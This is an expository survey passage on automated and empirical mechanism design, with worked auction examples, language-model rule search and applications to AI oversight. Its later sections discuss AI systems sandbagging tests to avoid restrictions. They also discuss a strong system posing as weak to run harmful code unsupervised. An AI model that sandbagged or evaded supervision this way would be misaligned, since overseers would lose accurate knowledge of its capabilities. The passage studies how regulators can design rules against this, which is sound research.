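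In *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, Vorobeychik and Reeves (2007) ran each search from five random starting points, then once more from the best result. When iterated best response did not converge for a candidate rule, they considered assuming that participants act at random or use the solver's last strategy. They discarded the candidate instead, because they could not predict play under it. This is cautious, but it means that the search can reject a good rule merely because the solver cannot handle it.

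### Constraints that hold for most types

A designer usually has to satisfy constraints as well as maximize a score. Participants must be willing to join, and an auctioneer who cares about the bidders' welfare may still need to cover its costs. Vorobeychik and colleagues note that if there were no minimum revenue, an auctioneer could pay each bidder a billion dollars to take part without lowering welfare. When a candidate breaks a constraint, the computer gives it a score of minus infinity.

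The participation constraint has to hold for every type, and with infinitely many types the computer cannot check them all. The method therefore asks only that the constraint hold for most types, and it tests this on a random sample. Suppose the constraint fails for an unknown share of types, and that before sampling every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If n random types all pass, the probability that the true share of failures exceeds p is (1 − p)^(n+1). To bring this probability down to α, the designer needs at least

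log α / log(1 − p) − 1

samples. Vorobeychik and colleagues used 50 samples, which gives 95% confidence that the constraint holds for at least 94% of types. The formula gives 47.4 for these figures, so 48 would have been enough. Covering 99% of types with the same confidence takes 298 samples, and covering 99.9% takes 2,994.

In practice the test is somewhat looser. A type's expected payoff depends on what the other participant might be, so the computer has to estimate it from another sample, and a bad estimate could make a sound rule appear to fail. Vorobeychik and Reeves therefore allow a small tolerance and discard the few types with the worst estimates in each group. The formula also applies to only one candidate at a time. A rule that fails for 6% of types still has about a 4.5% chance of passing a test with 50 samples, so a search that tries thousands of candidates may well pick one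 that passed by chance. Testing the final rule again on fresh types reduces this risk and takes little computation.

Vorobeychik and colleagues conjecture that a constraint which fails for a few types rarely matters in practice, because the designer can easily repair the rule or because the other types have little reason to change their behaviour. In all of their auctions, the rule the search chose satisfied the participation constraint for every type, within the tolerance. The conjecture is less reassuring for oversight rules, which often exist for the sake of rare types. Suppose a regulator requires that every developer with a dangerous model be better off disclosing it, and 3% of developers have such a model. A rule that fails for all of them would pass the 50-sample test more than one time in five. A regulator would do better to sample developers with dangerous models separately.

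### Results for the shared room

The roommates' auction is a good test because the equilibrium is known. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, a roommate with value t bids

s(t) = t / (3(h + k)) + k / (6(h + k)²)

The rule is truthful if s(t) = t, which requires h = 1/3 and k = 0, so SGA(1/3, 0) is the only truthful rule in the family. Vorobeychik and colleagues ran the search as though they did not know the formula and compared the results with the true optimum. The table gives their results for four objectives, including one (the loser's payoff) that only Vorobeychik and Reeves report.

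| Objective | Truthful rule | Best in the family | Search from (0.5, 0) | Search from random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between the winner's and loser's average payoffs | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 at (0, 1) | 1/9 at (0, 1) |
| Smallest average gap between their payoffs | 0.222 | 0.176 | 0.176 at (0.49, 1) | 0.176 at (0.29, 0.83) |
| Highest average payoff for the winner | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 at (0.21, 0) | 0.443 at (0.91, 0.03) |
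| Highest average payoff for the loser | 2/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 at (0, 0.4) | 0.271 at (0.13, 1) |

Cases where the loser does better than the winner cancel out others in the first measure of fairness but count as unfair in the second. The 2007 papers give no exact optimum for the second measure because the algebra is harder. The optimum is (3 − √2)/9, or about 0.1762, so the search found it to within rounding.

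The searches often ended at different values of h and k with the same score, because bidders adjust their bids. If h and k both double, everyone bids half as much and the winner pays the same amount. Only the share of the loser's bid in the payment, k/(h + k), affects the score. The problem is therefore easy, since it effectively has one parameter rather than two.

Before the bids come in, a roommate with value t expects a payoff of t²/2 + 1/6 under every rule in the family, so changing the rule makes neither roommate better or worse off. It only changes how much of this payoff comes from winning and how much from losing. Both roommates expect to do better than if they tossed a coin for the room, whatever their values.

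### A truthful rule outside the family

The best untruthful rule in the family has half the unfairness of the only truthful one. Vorobeychik and colleagues conclude that the revelation principle fails for this objective within their design space. The principle itself still holds, and the usual construction produces a truthful rule with the same result, but that rule lies outside the family.

Under SGA(0, 1), a roommate with value t bids t/3 + 1/6, and the winner pays the loser's bid. The truthful version asks both roommates for their values, gives the room to whoever reports the higher value, and has the winner pay t′/3 + 1/6, where t′ is the loser's report. If the values are 0.9 and 0.3, the winner pays about 0.267 under either rule. Honesty is an equilibrium because, if the other roommate is honest, a roommate with value t who reports r has an expected payoff of tr − r²/2 + 1/6, which is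 highest at r = t. For a value of 0.8, honesty yields 0.487, while reporting either 0.6 or 1 yields 0.467. The gap between the winner's and the loser's average payoffs is 1/9, as before.

The search could not find this rule because its payment includes a fixed amount, 1/6, and payments in the family have no fixed part. With a third parameter for a fixed payment, the family would contain a truthful rule with an unfairness of 1/9, and untruthful rules would lose their advantage on this measure. The truthful and untruthful rules here are both easy to compute, so computational difficulty does not explain the result. In Conitzer and Sandholm's staffing example, by contrast, the untruthful rule saved the company from a hard computation.

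A restricted family can even contain no truthful rule at all, in which case the revelation principle does not hold within it. Vorobeychik and Reeves give the example of a designer who may only run a first-price auction, which is not truthful. When a search finds that an untruthful rule beats the truthful ones, the designer should ask why the family leaves out the winner's truthful equivalent. The untruthful rule offers a real gain if a statute or the cost of collecting reports rules out that equivalent, but not if the designer never thought to add the parameter that would include it.

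There is a reasonable justification for leaving the fixed payment of 1/6 out of the roommates' auction. Vorobeychik and Reeves argue that an auction's rules should not depend on the range of the participants' values, and this payment does, since it has to be B/6 if values run from 0 to B. Suppose the designer believes that the largest possible value is 1 when it is really 2, and the roommates know this. Under the supposedly truthful rule, a roommate facing an honest rival gains by bidding 1/3 more than its value (or by bidding 2, if its value is above 5/3). Under SGA(0, 1), the roommates bid t/3 + 1/3 instead of t/3 + 1/6, and the rule remains the fairest in the family. As with the first-price auction, only the truthful version requires whoever runs it to know the range of values. But the designer also used the range to predict how the roommates would bid, so searching for the best rule still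 requires knowing it.

### Harder auctions

Vorobeychik and colleagues then tried a seven-parameter family of rules for an ordinary auction, in which a seller offers one item to two bidders who value it between 0 and 1. The higher bidder gets the item with probability q, and otherwise the lower bidder gets it. Each bidder pays a fixed amount plus a fraction of its own bid and a fraction of the other's, with the amount and fractions set separately for the winner and the loser. The family includes the first-price and second-price auctions, which each earn the seller 1/3 on average.

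When the objective was revenue, the search found a rule that earns about 0.3, which is close to 1/3 but less than any textbook auction would have earned. The rule is also strange, and a designer would find it hard to explain in public. Bidders bid 0.72t − 0.73, so every bid is negative, and the loser pays more on average (0.17) than the winner (0.13).

Vorobeychik and colleagues leave open what the highest revenue in this family is. Myerson's theory of optimal auctions, published in 1981, gives an answer. With these values, the theory counts a sale to a bidder with value t as worth 2t − 1 to the seller. Every rule in the family always hands the item to one of the bidders, and the higher of the two values is 2/3 on average, so no rule that both bidders would willingly join can earn more than 2 × 2/3 − 1, which is 1/3. The theory also explains the shortfall. The search stopped at q = 0.96 instead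 of 1, so the lower bidder sometimes gets the item, and this alone reduces the maximum to 0.307. (If the seller could keep the item when both bids are low, it could earn 5/12, or about 0.417. Vorobeychik and Reeves put this figure at 0.425.)

The search for the highest welfare found a rule with q = 1 in which higher values lead to higher bids, so the item always goes to the bidder who values it more and welfare reaches its maximum of 2/3. The rule earns the seller about 0.2. Because even the bidder with the lowest value expects to gain from taking part, the seller can charge each bidder an entry fee without driving anyone away, which raises revenue to about 0.33. With this fee, the rule earns more than the one found by the search for the highest revenue, even though an entry fee would add about 0.006 to that rule's revenue too. Vorobeychik and Reeves take this as a sign of synergy between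 the two aims. Myerson's theory explains it, because in this family both revenue and welfare are highest when the item always goes to the bidder who values it more.

The last set of tests used "vicious" bidders, who dislike their rival doing well. Each bidder's payoff is 5/7 of its own gain minus 2/7 of its rival's. Competing firms may have preferences like these. In a second-price auction the loser's bid sets the price, so vicious bidders bid more than their value to make a winning rival pay more. In equilibrium, a bidder with value t bids 7t/9 + 2/9, so even a bidder with value zero bids 2/9. The auction earns 0.48, but it violates the participation constraint.

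The search for the highest revenue found a rule that satisfies the participation constraint and earns 0.44. The search for the highest welfare reached 0.54 with a rule that breaks the constraint, though the seller could fix this by paying each bidder 0.065 and still make money. The best rule came from a search that gave revenue and welfare equal weight. After a similar adjustment, it satisfies the constraint, has the highest possible welfare and earns 0.52. This is more than the second-price auction earns, and no one had derived such a rule by hand.

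The earlier search, which maximized revenue alone, stopped at 0.44, so that success also shows how much it had missed. Vorobeychik and colleagues credit part of the improvement to dropping the minimum revenue constraint and making revenue part of the objective. A candidate that violates a hard constraint scores minus infinity whether it misses by a little or a lot, so the scores don't show whether the search is getting closer. When revenue counts towards the score, small improvements show up. In either case, the designer learns only that the family contains a rule at least as good as the one found. Finding out how much better the best rule is requires a theoretical bound like Myerson's, which few realistic problems have.

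### Judging a rule by its worst case

The journal version, *Constrained automated mechanism design for infinite games of incomplete information* (2012), extends the method to worst-case design, in which the designer judges a rule by the worst combination of types that could occur instead of by the average over all of them. The score therefore no longer weights each combination by its prior probability, although participants may still use the prior to choose their strategies.

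The roommates' auction shows how much this can change the choice of rule. SGA(0, 1) is the fairest rule in the family on average, but its worst case is when one roommate values the room at 1 and the other at 0. The winner then pays 1/6 and gains 5/6, while the loser gains 1/6, a gap of 2/3. Under the truthful rule, the winner would pay 1/3 and the gap would be 1/3, the largest that rule produces. SGA(0, 1) can also leave the winner with a loss. If both values are close to 0, the winner pays about 1/6, whereas under the truthful rule the winner pays a third of their value and never takes a loss. A designer who wants to limit the worst gap would choose the truthful rule or any other rule with k = 0, since these all lead to the same payments.

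Oversight has both average-case and worst-case objectives. A regulator may want to keep the average delay to safe models short and to ensure that no developer has a strong reason to hide a catastrophic flaw. The worst case is harder to find because a random sample of types can easily miss the worst combination.

### What the method needs

Most limits of the 2007 search come from the solver it needs for the induced game. Reeves and Wellman's program handles only two players with piecewise linear payoffs. The designer must also know the distribution of types, and all the tests used independent values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. A regulator would rarely know the distribution of developers' costs so precisely and would usually face more than two developers.

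*The Positronic Economist* (Thompson, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2017) points out that iterated best response can fail to converge and cannot find equilibria in which participants choose at random between actions. Vorobeychik and Wellman acknowledge that convergence is guaranteed only under very restrictive conditions. They developed an alternative that provably converges to an equilibrium, if one exists, under milder conditions, but iterated best response did better in their experiments.

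Even when the solver works, it returns a single equilibrium, and the induced game may have others. Reeves and Wellman found this in a game with two suppliers, each with a private production cost between 0 and 1. Together they can sell a product for about 1.55, and each demands a share. If the demands add up to no more than 1.55, each supplier gets what it demanded; otherwise, neither gets anything. The solver alternated between two strategies that together form an equilibrium. One supplier always demands 0.75, and the other demands about 0.80 unless its cost is higher than that. But any other split of the 1.55 also gives an equilibrium. Reeves and Wellman also worked out by hand an equilibrium in which both suppliers use the same strategy, which the solver had missed. The search scores a rule by the equilibrium the solver returns, so a rule with a high score may do much worse if the participants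 settle on another one. The usual defence is that the designer can suggest an equilibrium to the participants, and none of them will then want to deviate from it.

Designers can get past the limit of two players by simulating the game and allowing only simple strategies. In slides titled *Strategic Analysis with Simulation-Based Games* (Vorobeychik, 2011), advertisers compete for places next to search results, and each is assumed to bid a fixed fraction of what a click is worth to it. The search engine raises a measure of each advert's quality to a power between 0 and 1, multiplies the result by the bid, and ranks the advertisers by this score. The power is the only parameter. In the analysis, a power of 0, which ignores quality, nearly always earned the most money, except for keywords with very strong competition.

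*Automated Mechanism Design: A Survey* (Curry, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yahoo increased its revenue by millions of dollars by optimising a single parameter of its advertising auctions. According to the survey, there is no known case of a very general automated method being used to run a mechanism of such importance. Most of the research it covers is limited to searching among truthful direct mechanisms. More recent work on indirect rules includes *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2025), which trains a model of a whole family of games so that the designer does not have to analyse each candidate rule from scratch.

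## Learned game models and language models as search tools

Few real rules create games simple enough for an exact solver. A designer who cannot write down formulas for the payoffs can often still build a simulator, a program that takes everyone's strategies and returns each participant's payoff. In *empirical mechanism design*, the designer runs the simulator many times, estimates the game that the rules create, and predicts how participants would play it. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) lists three ways in which the estimated game can differ from the real one. The simulator may misrepresent the real situation, it usually covers only some of the available strategies, and the payoffs are estimated from limited and noisy data. More runs reduce the noise but don't fix the other two problems.

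*Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) examined a competition between trading programs that ran simulated supply chains. The organisers wanted to stop the programs from buying so many parts at the start, and had changed the rules several times without success. Charging more for storage should discourage early buying. According to Gatchel and Wellman, the study analysed the game at five storage costs, and none of them deterred early buying without making the business unprofitable. The 2006 paper concluded that no reasonable setting was likely to have worked. A regulator who gets a result like this has reason to change the form of the rule and not just its numbers.

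### How many simulations a prediction needs

A participant's *regret* is the most it could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Everyone's regret is zero in an exact equilibrium and small in an approximate one. Regret is a difference between two payoffs, so if every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one, estimated regret is off by at most 2ε. In an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, therefore, no participant can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies in the simulated game.

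Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove this in both directions. Every equilibrium of the simulated game has a regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game, so a designer who collects all strategies within that bound will find every equilibrium. Each strategy collected has a true regret of at most 4ε. This helps with a weakness of the 2007 search, which scored each rule by whichever equilibrium its solver returned.

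The guarantee takes a lot of computing. Suppose three developers each have four strategies. That gives 64 combinations and, with one payoff per developer, 192 payoffs to estimate. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, we can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, to calculate how many runs are needed. Being 95% confident that all 192 estimates are within 0.05 takes about 1,790 runs of each combination, or about 115,000 runs for one candidate rule. Getting within 0.01 takes 25 times as many. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues reduce the number with a method that stops sampling a payoff once its estimate is good enough. In their experiments, the estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicts.

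*Empirical Mechanism Design* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2020) combines error bounds of this kind with *Bayesian optimisation*. Simulated annealing compares only the current rule with one alternative. Bayesian optimisation uses all the scores so far to estimate the score of every untried setting and the uncertainty of each estimate, then tries a setting that has a good chance of being an improvement. The scores are uncertain because they come from approximate equilibria of an estimated game, so the method accounts for the size of that error. If two audit rates score 0.60 and 0.62 and either score could be off by 0.05, the search should not treat the second as clearly better. In a simplified model of the exchanges where advertisers buy space, this approach outperformed standard search methods.

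### One model for a whole family of auctions

Earlier studies estimated a separate game for each setting, so they could analyse only a few, such as the five storage costs. Gatchel and Wellman instead trained neural networks to predict payoffs across a family of auctions and used them to analyse 300 settings.

In their auction, a search engine sells four advertising slots to five bidders. A bidder's type is its value per click and a quality score. The search engine multiplies each bid by the bidder's quality score and ignores any result below a reserve price, the only number the designer sets. Bidders submit a first bid, see which slot they would get and what each slot would cost, and may then revise their bid. A revision arrives in time only with a certain probability, so the first bid matters too. Each bidder uses one of ten strategies or picks among them at random. One strategy is to bid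 two less than a click is worth at first, then switch to the bid that would be best if nobody else changed theirs.

Gatchel and Wellman compared two kinds of network. The baseline takes the reserve price and the mix of strategies the other bidders use, and predicts the average payoff of each of the ten strategies. The other kind also takes the bidder's own type, and averaging its predictions over a thousand or more random types also gives an average payoff for each strategy. They trained six networks of each kind on reserve prices up to 8 and tested them on prices from 0.05 to 15.

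To find an equilibrium, the computer starts from a mix of the ten strategies and repeatedly increases the share of those that the network predicts will do better than average. When the predicted regret is 0.01 or less, it treats the mix as a candidate equilibrium. It then runs the simulator again to check whether the true regret is also that low.

| | Baseline network | Network that also uses the bidder's type |
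|---|---|---|
| Proposed equilibria rejected, reserve price up to 8 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Proposed equilibria rejected, reserve price above 8 | 43.7% | 1.9% |
| Reserve prices above 8 with no confirmed equilibrium (of 140) | 69 | 2 |

Both kinds of network did equally well within the range of the training data, but at reserve prices above 8, the baseline's proposals were close to useless without a check. Gatchel and Wellman suggest this is because only bidders with a high enough value and quality can win a slot at a high reserve price, and these few can profit by bidding well below their value. A network that takes the type as an input can learn this pattern from lower reserve prices, but the pattern is lost in an average over all types. The advantage depends on having enough data. When they trained the networks only on reserve prices up to 4 or 5, both kinds extrapolated about equally well.

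Revenue was highest at reserve prices between about 6 and 8, near the edge of the training data. The baseline left so many gaps above 8 that the designer could not rule out a second peak around 11. The other networks filled those gaps and showed that revenue falls there. A regulator considering a fine larger than any it has simulated would face the same problem.

The fresh simulator runs take little compute compared with generating the training data, and they exposed the baseline's errors. They also let a designer use a learned model without trusting it completely, at least for the strategies the simulator includes.

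Some reserve prices had several equilibria with noticeably different revenues. Gatchel and Wellman found that scoring each price by the first equilibrium the computer returned was unreliable, because it could return different equilibria for neighbouring prices. They instead averaged the revenue over all the equilibria they found. A cautious regulator might prefer to use the worst equilibrium.

The study also tested whether simulated annealing and hill climbing, which moves to a neighbouring price whenever that improves the score, could find a good reserve price without analysing all 300. With five random starting points, the average best revenue was within 2.25% of the best on the full grid, and the searches analysed only 30–50% as many prices. The saving is modest because there is only one parameter. With six parameters and 20 possible values for each, a full grid would have 64 million settings,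 and local search would be the only practical choice. The study does not show how close local search would come to the best setting in that case.

### A strategy from outside the set

Gatchel and Wellman then let one bidder choose among the ten strategies according to its type. They divided types into five equally likely groups, ordered by quality-adjusted maximum bid, and used the network to pick the best strategy for each group. If the other bidders kept to a confirmed equilibrium at one of the best reserve prices, a bidder using this combined strategy gained more than 0.01, and new simulator runs confirmed the gain.

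The equilibria are still approximate equilibria among the original ten strategies, but the test shows that they are not once bidders can combine those strategies, as real bidders could. More simulator runs with the original ten would not have revealed this. The predicted revenues depend on these equilibria, so the best reserve price may also change. To find out, one would have to add the combined strategies to the model and solve the games again.

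A designer who simulates too few strategies can badly mispredict how developers will respond to the flaw rule. Concealing a flaw costs a developer $12 million on average. Suppose disclosing it causes a delay that is equally likely to cost anything from zero to $20 million, and the designer's simulator has only two strategies, "always disclose" and "always conceal". Always disclosing costs $10 million on average, so the designer predicts that every developer with a flaw will disclose it. But a developer can instead disclose only when delay would cost less than $12 million, which lowers its average cost to $8.4 million. With this third strategy available, 40% of developers with a flaw conceal it.

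### Offering prices to one participant at a time

A designer can avoid predicting an equilibrium by using only rules that give each participant an obvious best choice. In a *sequential price mechanism*, the seller approaches bidders one at a time and offers each the remaining items at fixed prices. The bidder takes whatever it likes best at those prices, or nothing, and the seller moves on. The mechanism is indirect because bidders never report their values. Choosing honestly is a dominant strategy because a bidder's choice affects neither its own prices nor whether it gets another offer.

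When a seller has one item and two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best take-it-or-leave-it prices are 5/8 for the first bidder and, if that bidder refuses, 1/2 for the second. This earns 25/64 on average, or about 0.391, compared with 0.333 for a first-price or second-price auction and 0.417 for the best possible mechanism. Each bidder says only yes or no, and the seller does not have to work out how they will bid against each other.

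When there are more items, the best price for the next bidder can depend on what earlier bidders did. Suppose a seller has two identical items and two bidders who want one each. Both value an item at 10 or both value it at 4, with equal probability. If the seller has to set its prices in advance, it does best by asking both for 10, which earns 10 on average. If it instead asks the first bidder for 10, then asks the second for 10 if the first accepted and 4 if the first refused, it earns 12 on average. The first bidder still has no reason to lie, because its answer changes only the other bidder's price.

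Twenty bidders who each say yes or no can produce about a million sequences of answers, too many for a designer to work out the best offer after each one by hand. *Reinforcement learning* can find good offers by trial and error. A program runs many simulated sales, tries different orders and prices, and gradually favours those that raise the total score. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the method suits problems where building a simulator is easier than specifying a full model. It can also settle on a poor solution without any sign of this. In a sequential price mechanism, a poor solution lowers the designer's score, but honesty remains optimal for bidders whatever prices the program learned. Neural-network auctions, by contrast, have to be trained to make honesty optimal.

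The guarantee requires that no bidder gets a second offer, because a bidder who expected a lower price later might refuse the first. It also requires bidders to care only about their own purchases. The vicious bidders of the previous section might refuse an item, or buy one they don't want, to change what a rival has to pay. Competing AI developers could have similar motives if a regulator's offer to one depended on another's answer.

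### Rules that a language model writes

The methods described so far adjust numbers in a rule whose form a person has chosen. A language model can also vary the form, by writing each candidate rule as a short program or text. The designer's software keeps a collection of candidates, scores each one, shows some of the better ones to the language model and asks for new versions. It then keeps the best and repeats. This is still black-box search, and several systems published in 2026 work this way. They differ greatly in how much participants can react to a new rule.

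#### Voting on public projects

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects a city should fund. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) uses a language model to write Python functions that give each project a priority score based on its cost, the budget and the ballots. The city funds projects in order of priority, skipping any it can no longer afford. A candidate rule scores well if voters get a lot of what they voted for, but loses a full point if its fairness is below a set level. The fairness measure applies to groups of voters who support the same projects and whose share of the budget would pay for them. If 30% of voters want the same projects, and those projects cost 30% of the budget, each of these voters should get at least that much value from whatever the city funds.

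Thach and colleagues used records of 617 real votes in the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. They ran the search on small votes and tested the resulting rules mainly on votes with at least 1,000 participants. In the large votes where residents marked the projects they approved of, the new rules achieved 81% of the highest possible welfare, measured by the money spent on projects each voter supported, and a fairness score of 0.90 out of 1. The closest existing rule, a version of the Method of Equal Shares, achieved 80% and 0.93. Funding the most popular projects first, which is the most common practice, achieved 97% but a fairness score of only 0.69. In a separate test on smaller votes, the new rules were slightly better than the Equal Shares version on both measures.

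The ballots in these tests are fixed records, so the tests cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only when people respond to the new rules. One of the rules scores each project by dividing the square root of its approval rate by one plus its share of the budget. Suppose 64% of voters approve a park that would use 80% of the budget, and 49% approve a clinic that would use 40%. The park scores 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and the clinic scores 0.7/1.4, or 0.5. The city funds the clinic first, and the remaining 60% of the budget is too little for the park. But if the park's supporters propose it as two projects of 40% each, and the same voters approve both, each half scores 0.57. The city then funds both halves and has too little left for the clinic.

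#### Constitutions for groups of agents

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for written rules that help AI agents work together. Six language-model agents, in two teams of three, move around a six-by-six grid for 40 turns and collect materials for their team's building project. They can also send messages, steal and attack. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed the least, so at most two can survive. A constitution is a prioritized list of rules in plain English. Its score is 0.5 times the share of the projects completed, plus 0.3 times the share of agents that survive, minus 0.2 times a measure of conflict. Because at most two of the six agents can survive, the maximum score is 0.6.

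The best constitution from the search averaged 0.556 over ten runs. One instructing agents to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249, and one that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in a single attempt, with a full description of the game, averaged 0.332. The top rule in the winning constitution was to deposit materials as soon as possible. Its agents spent 0.9% of their actions on communication, compared with 62% under "helpful, harmless and honest", where agents used up their turns announcing plans. The comparison somewhat favors the search because the other two constitutions were written without trial runs, and a person who could test and revise a draft might also have noticed the wasted turns.

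The search is also noisy. It scored each candidate on only two runs. The winner's score fell from 0.577 during the search to 0.556 over ten runs, as expected when picking the highest of many noisy scores. Three searches that used one population of candidates instead of three had best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536.

The agents read the constitution in their instructions and mostly obey it, but their underlying model does not change. Kumar and colleagues point out that harming a rival makes sense in this game because survival depends on an agent's rank. An agent under the winning constitution might therefore live longer by stealing from the others, and the stability score doesn't measure this incentive. A designer could measure it by telling one agent to care only about its own survival while the other five follow the constitution, then comparing how often that agent survives with how often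 it survives when it obeys. The difference would be a lower bound on its regret. For rules that bind agents with different owners, this bound would matter more than the stability score when everyone obeys.

#### Hospital rules and the people who game them

Participants react much more in the hospital simulator from *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). An administrator sets care teams' capacity, the size of their bonuses, the performance measures, and how strongly pay depends on profit and on quality. Care teams can respond in five ways: recording patients as sicker than they are to get higher payments (*up-coding*), turning difficult patients away, delaying them, varying their treatment effort, and changing who gets scarce resources.

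Before searching for rules, Wang and colleagues changed one setting at a time. More frequent audits reduced up-coding, but the teams then favoured easy patients more than twice as strongly. Larger bonuses made measured performance a worse guide to health, with the correlation between the two falling from −0.45 without bonuses to −0.84 with the largest bonus pool. An AI regulator that audits for one kind of flaw could similarly lead developers to look less for other kinds. A simulator that includes only one way to game a rule will make audits look more effective than they are.

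In the search, a language model edited short programs that compute the administrator's settings. Every line remains readable, so officials can check what a rule does. When the objective was profit alone, the search raised up-coding from 76% to 81%. The main test used a mixed objective that rewards funds and reputation and penalises up-coding, rejected patients and unsafe waits. The table compares the result with a profit-seeking program and with the best of the programs the search started from.

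| Program | Score on the mixed objective | Average wait | Patients rejected | Up-coding | Funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking | 13.580 | 1.784 | 6.8% | 75.8% | 7,288 |
| Best at the start of the search | 13.607 | 1.674 | 5.8% | 0% | 5,446 |
| Best after the search | 13.876 | 1.727 | 3.3% | 0% | 5,481 |

Compared with the profit-seeking program, the final one eliminates up-coding, halves rejections and keeps 75% of the funds. But the best starting program had already eliminated up-coding, so the search's contribution was to cut rejections from 5.8% to 3.3%, with slightly longer waits. When Wang and colleagues started the search from a neutral collection instead, it failed to find a comparable program. The language model was therefore refining good ideas it had been given, and a designer without such ideas should expect weaker results.

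The care teams follow fixed formulas. For example, they choose a billing category by weighing the extra payment against the expected audit penalty and an ethical cost. They react when the administrator changes the incentives, but they do not look for the best response or invent new ways to game the rules. Wang and colleagues describe this as a deliberate simplification and leave open how closely it matches the behavior of fully strategic providers.

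A more serious problem is that the search could also edit some numbers in the care teams' own formulas, including those for effort, resource use and the choice of billing category. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the simulated teams behave better, which no real administrator could do by editing a rule. The final test used new random patients but did not let the teams search for a better response to the finished program. A designer could check for better responses by freezing the rule, restoring the teams' original formulas and searching for the responses that pay the teams most.

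*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search in which a language model would write the rules for cooperation between AI agents, the agents would look for loopholes, and the language model would trace any losses back to the wording and revise it. The paper describes a way to evaluate this loop, but has no measurements yet of whether the revised rules are harder to exploit.

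## The case for keeping truthful direct reports in AI oversight

A search can only return the best rule it has tried, whether it adjusts numbers or rewrites text. Researchers study truthful direct mechanisms to learn how well any rule could do, not because they expect a regulator to collect full reports. For example, researchers needed Myerson's theory, which starts from truthful mechanisms, to tell how close the seven-parameter auction search had come to the highest revenue its family allowed.

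The theory can also show that a goal is out of reach. Suppose villagers must agree unanimously to pay for draining a marsh, and each privately knows how much they would benefit. Everyone has a reason to understate their benefit, and in a large village one person's report hardly affects whether the project goes ahead. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, says that the chance of funding such a project tends to zero as the number of people grows, and that this can happen even if everyone knows the project would make them all better off. The paper adds that this may partly explain why English villages, which did not require unanimity, drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which did. A regulator that wanted AI developers to pay for a shared testing laboratory by unanimous consent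 would have the same problem. A search over payment formulas would keep finding poor ones without showing that the unanimity requirement was the cause.

### Agents that can hide capabilities but not fake them

Bergemann and colleagues apply this approach to AI agents, whose types include what they want, what they can do and what they know. The designer receives a report, recommends an action, and attaches rewards or prohibitions to the agent's possible actions. The agent may then learn something new before it acts. A report can be any behaviour before deployment that the designer takes into account, such as evaluation scores, an interview or a record of good conduct on probation. A policy that grants permissions based on test results therefore uses reports in this sense, without anyone having to write down a full type.

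An agent can hide a capability in tests but not fake one. The paper represents this with a *verification order*, in which one type ranks at least as high as another if it can pass every test the other can. An agent can pose as any type at or below its own in this order, but no others.

The revelation principle still holds under this restriction, provided that an agent able to pose as another type can also send every message available to that type. The proof is nearly the same as before, but it needs this assumption because an agent posing as another type must have been able to send that type's message in the old mechanism.

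The designer must also deter combinations of lies and disobedience. Suppose a company supervises strong systems closely but lets weak ones run code unsupervised, because they can do little harm. A strong system may gain a lot by posing as weak and then running harmful code, even if it would gain nothing by posing as weak and doing only its assigned tasks, or by disobeying under supervision. Separate checks for honesty and obedience would miss this, and so would a simulator in which agents can misbehave in only one way at a time.

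### Sandbagging

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming in tests. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models sandbagged after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of capabilities. They use a simple model to study when a designer can still make good use of test results.

In the model, the right action is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the AI system observes θ. If the system takes action a, the human's loss is (a − θ)² and the system's own loss is (a − θ − b)², so the system's loss is lowest when it overshoots θ by its bias, b. A system with capability c cannot take actions above c. The human can also impose a cap, such as a spending limit, which can depend on the capability the system demonstrates in tests. The system chooses θ + b unless its capability or the cap prevents it.

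If the human knew the system's type, the best cap would be 1 − b, so more biased systems would need tighter caps. A system that could not reach 1 − b anyway would need no cap. With a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7. It binds whenever θ is above 0.4, and the average of θ in those cases is 0.7, so 0.7 is the best single action for them.

When the human doesn't know the AI's type, a cap that tightens as measured capability rises would reward sandbagging, so the cap can only stay level or loosen. Whether this constraint matters depends on how the AI's bias varies with capability.

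Suppose capability ranges from 0.5 to 1, and bias falls steadily from 0.3 for the least capable systems to 0.1 for the most capable. The ideal cap then loosens with capability and reaches 0.9 at the top. The human does as well as with full information, because no system gains by posing as a weaker one, and the weaker, more biased systems can't pass the tests required for a looser cap.

Now suppose bias rises from 0.1 to 0.3 instead. The ideal cap is about 0.79 for a system with capability 0.79 but only 0.7 for the most capable system, so the most capable system would pose as the weaker one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the human's best option in this case is one cap for all systems, so the tests don't help set it. If all capabilities in the range are equally likely, the best common cap is about 0.75.

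Not knowing the system's type adds little to the loss in this example. For the most capable system, the human's average loss is 0.072 without a cap, 0.055 with the common cap and 0.054 with the ideal one. Even so, the theorem implies that a regulator should find out whether more capable systems are also more misaligned before it builds a rule around capability tests. A search over schedules of caps might find the same common cap, provided the simulated systems could sandbag, but it would not show that the result holds for every distribution of capabilities.

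### A weak monitor for a strong system

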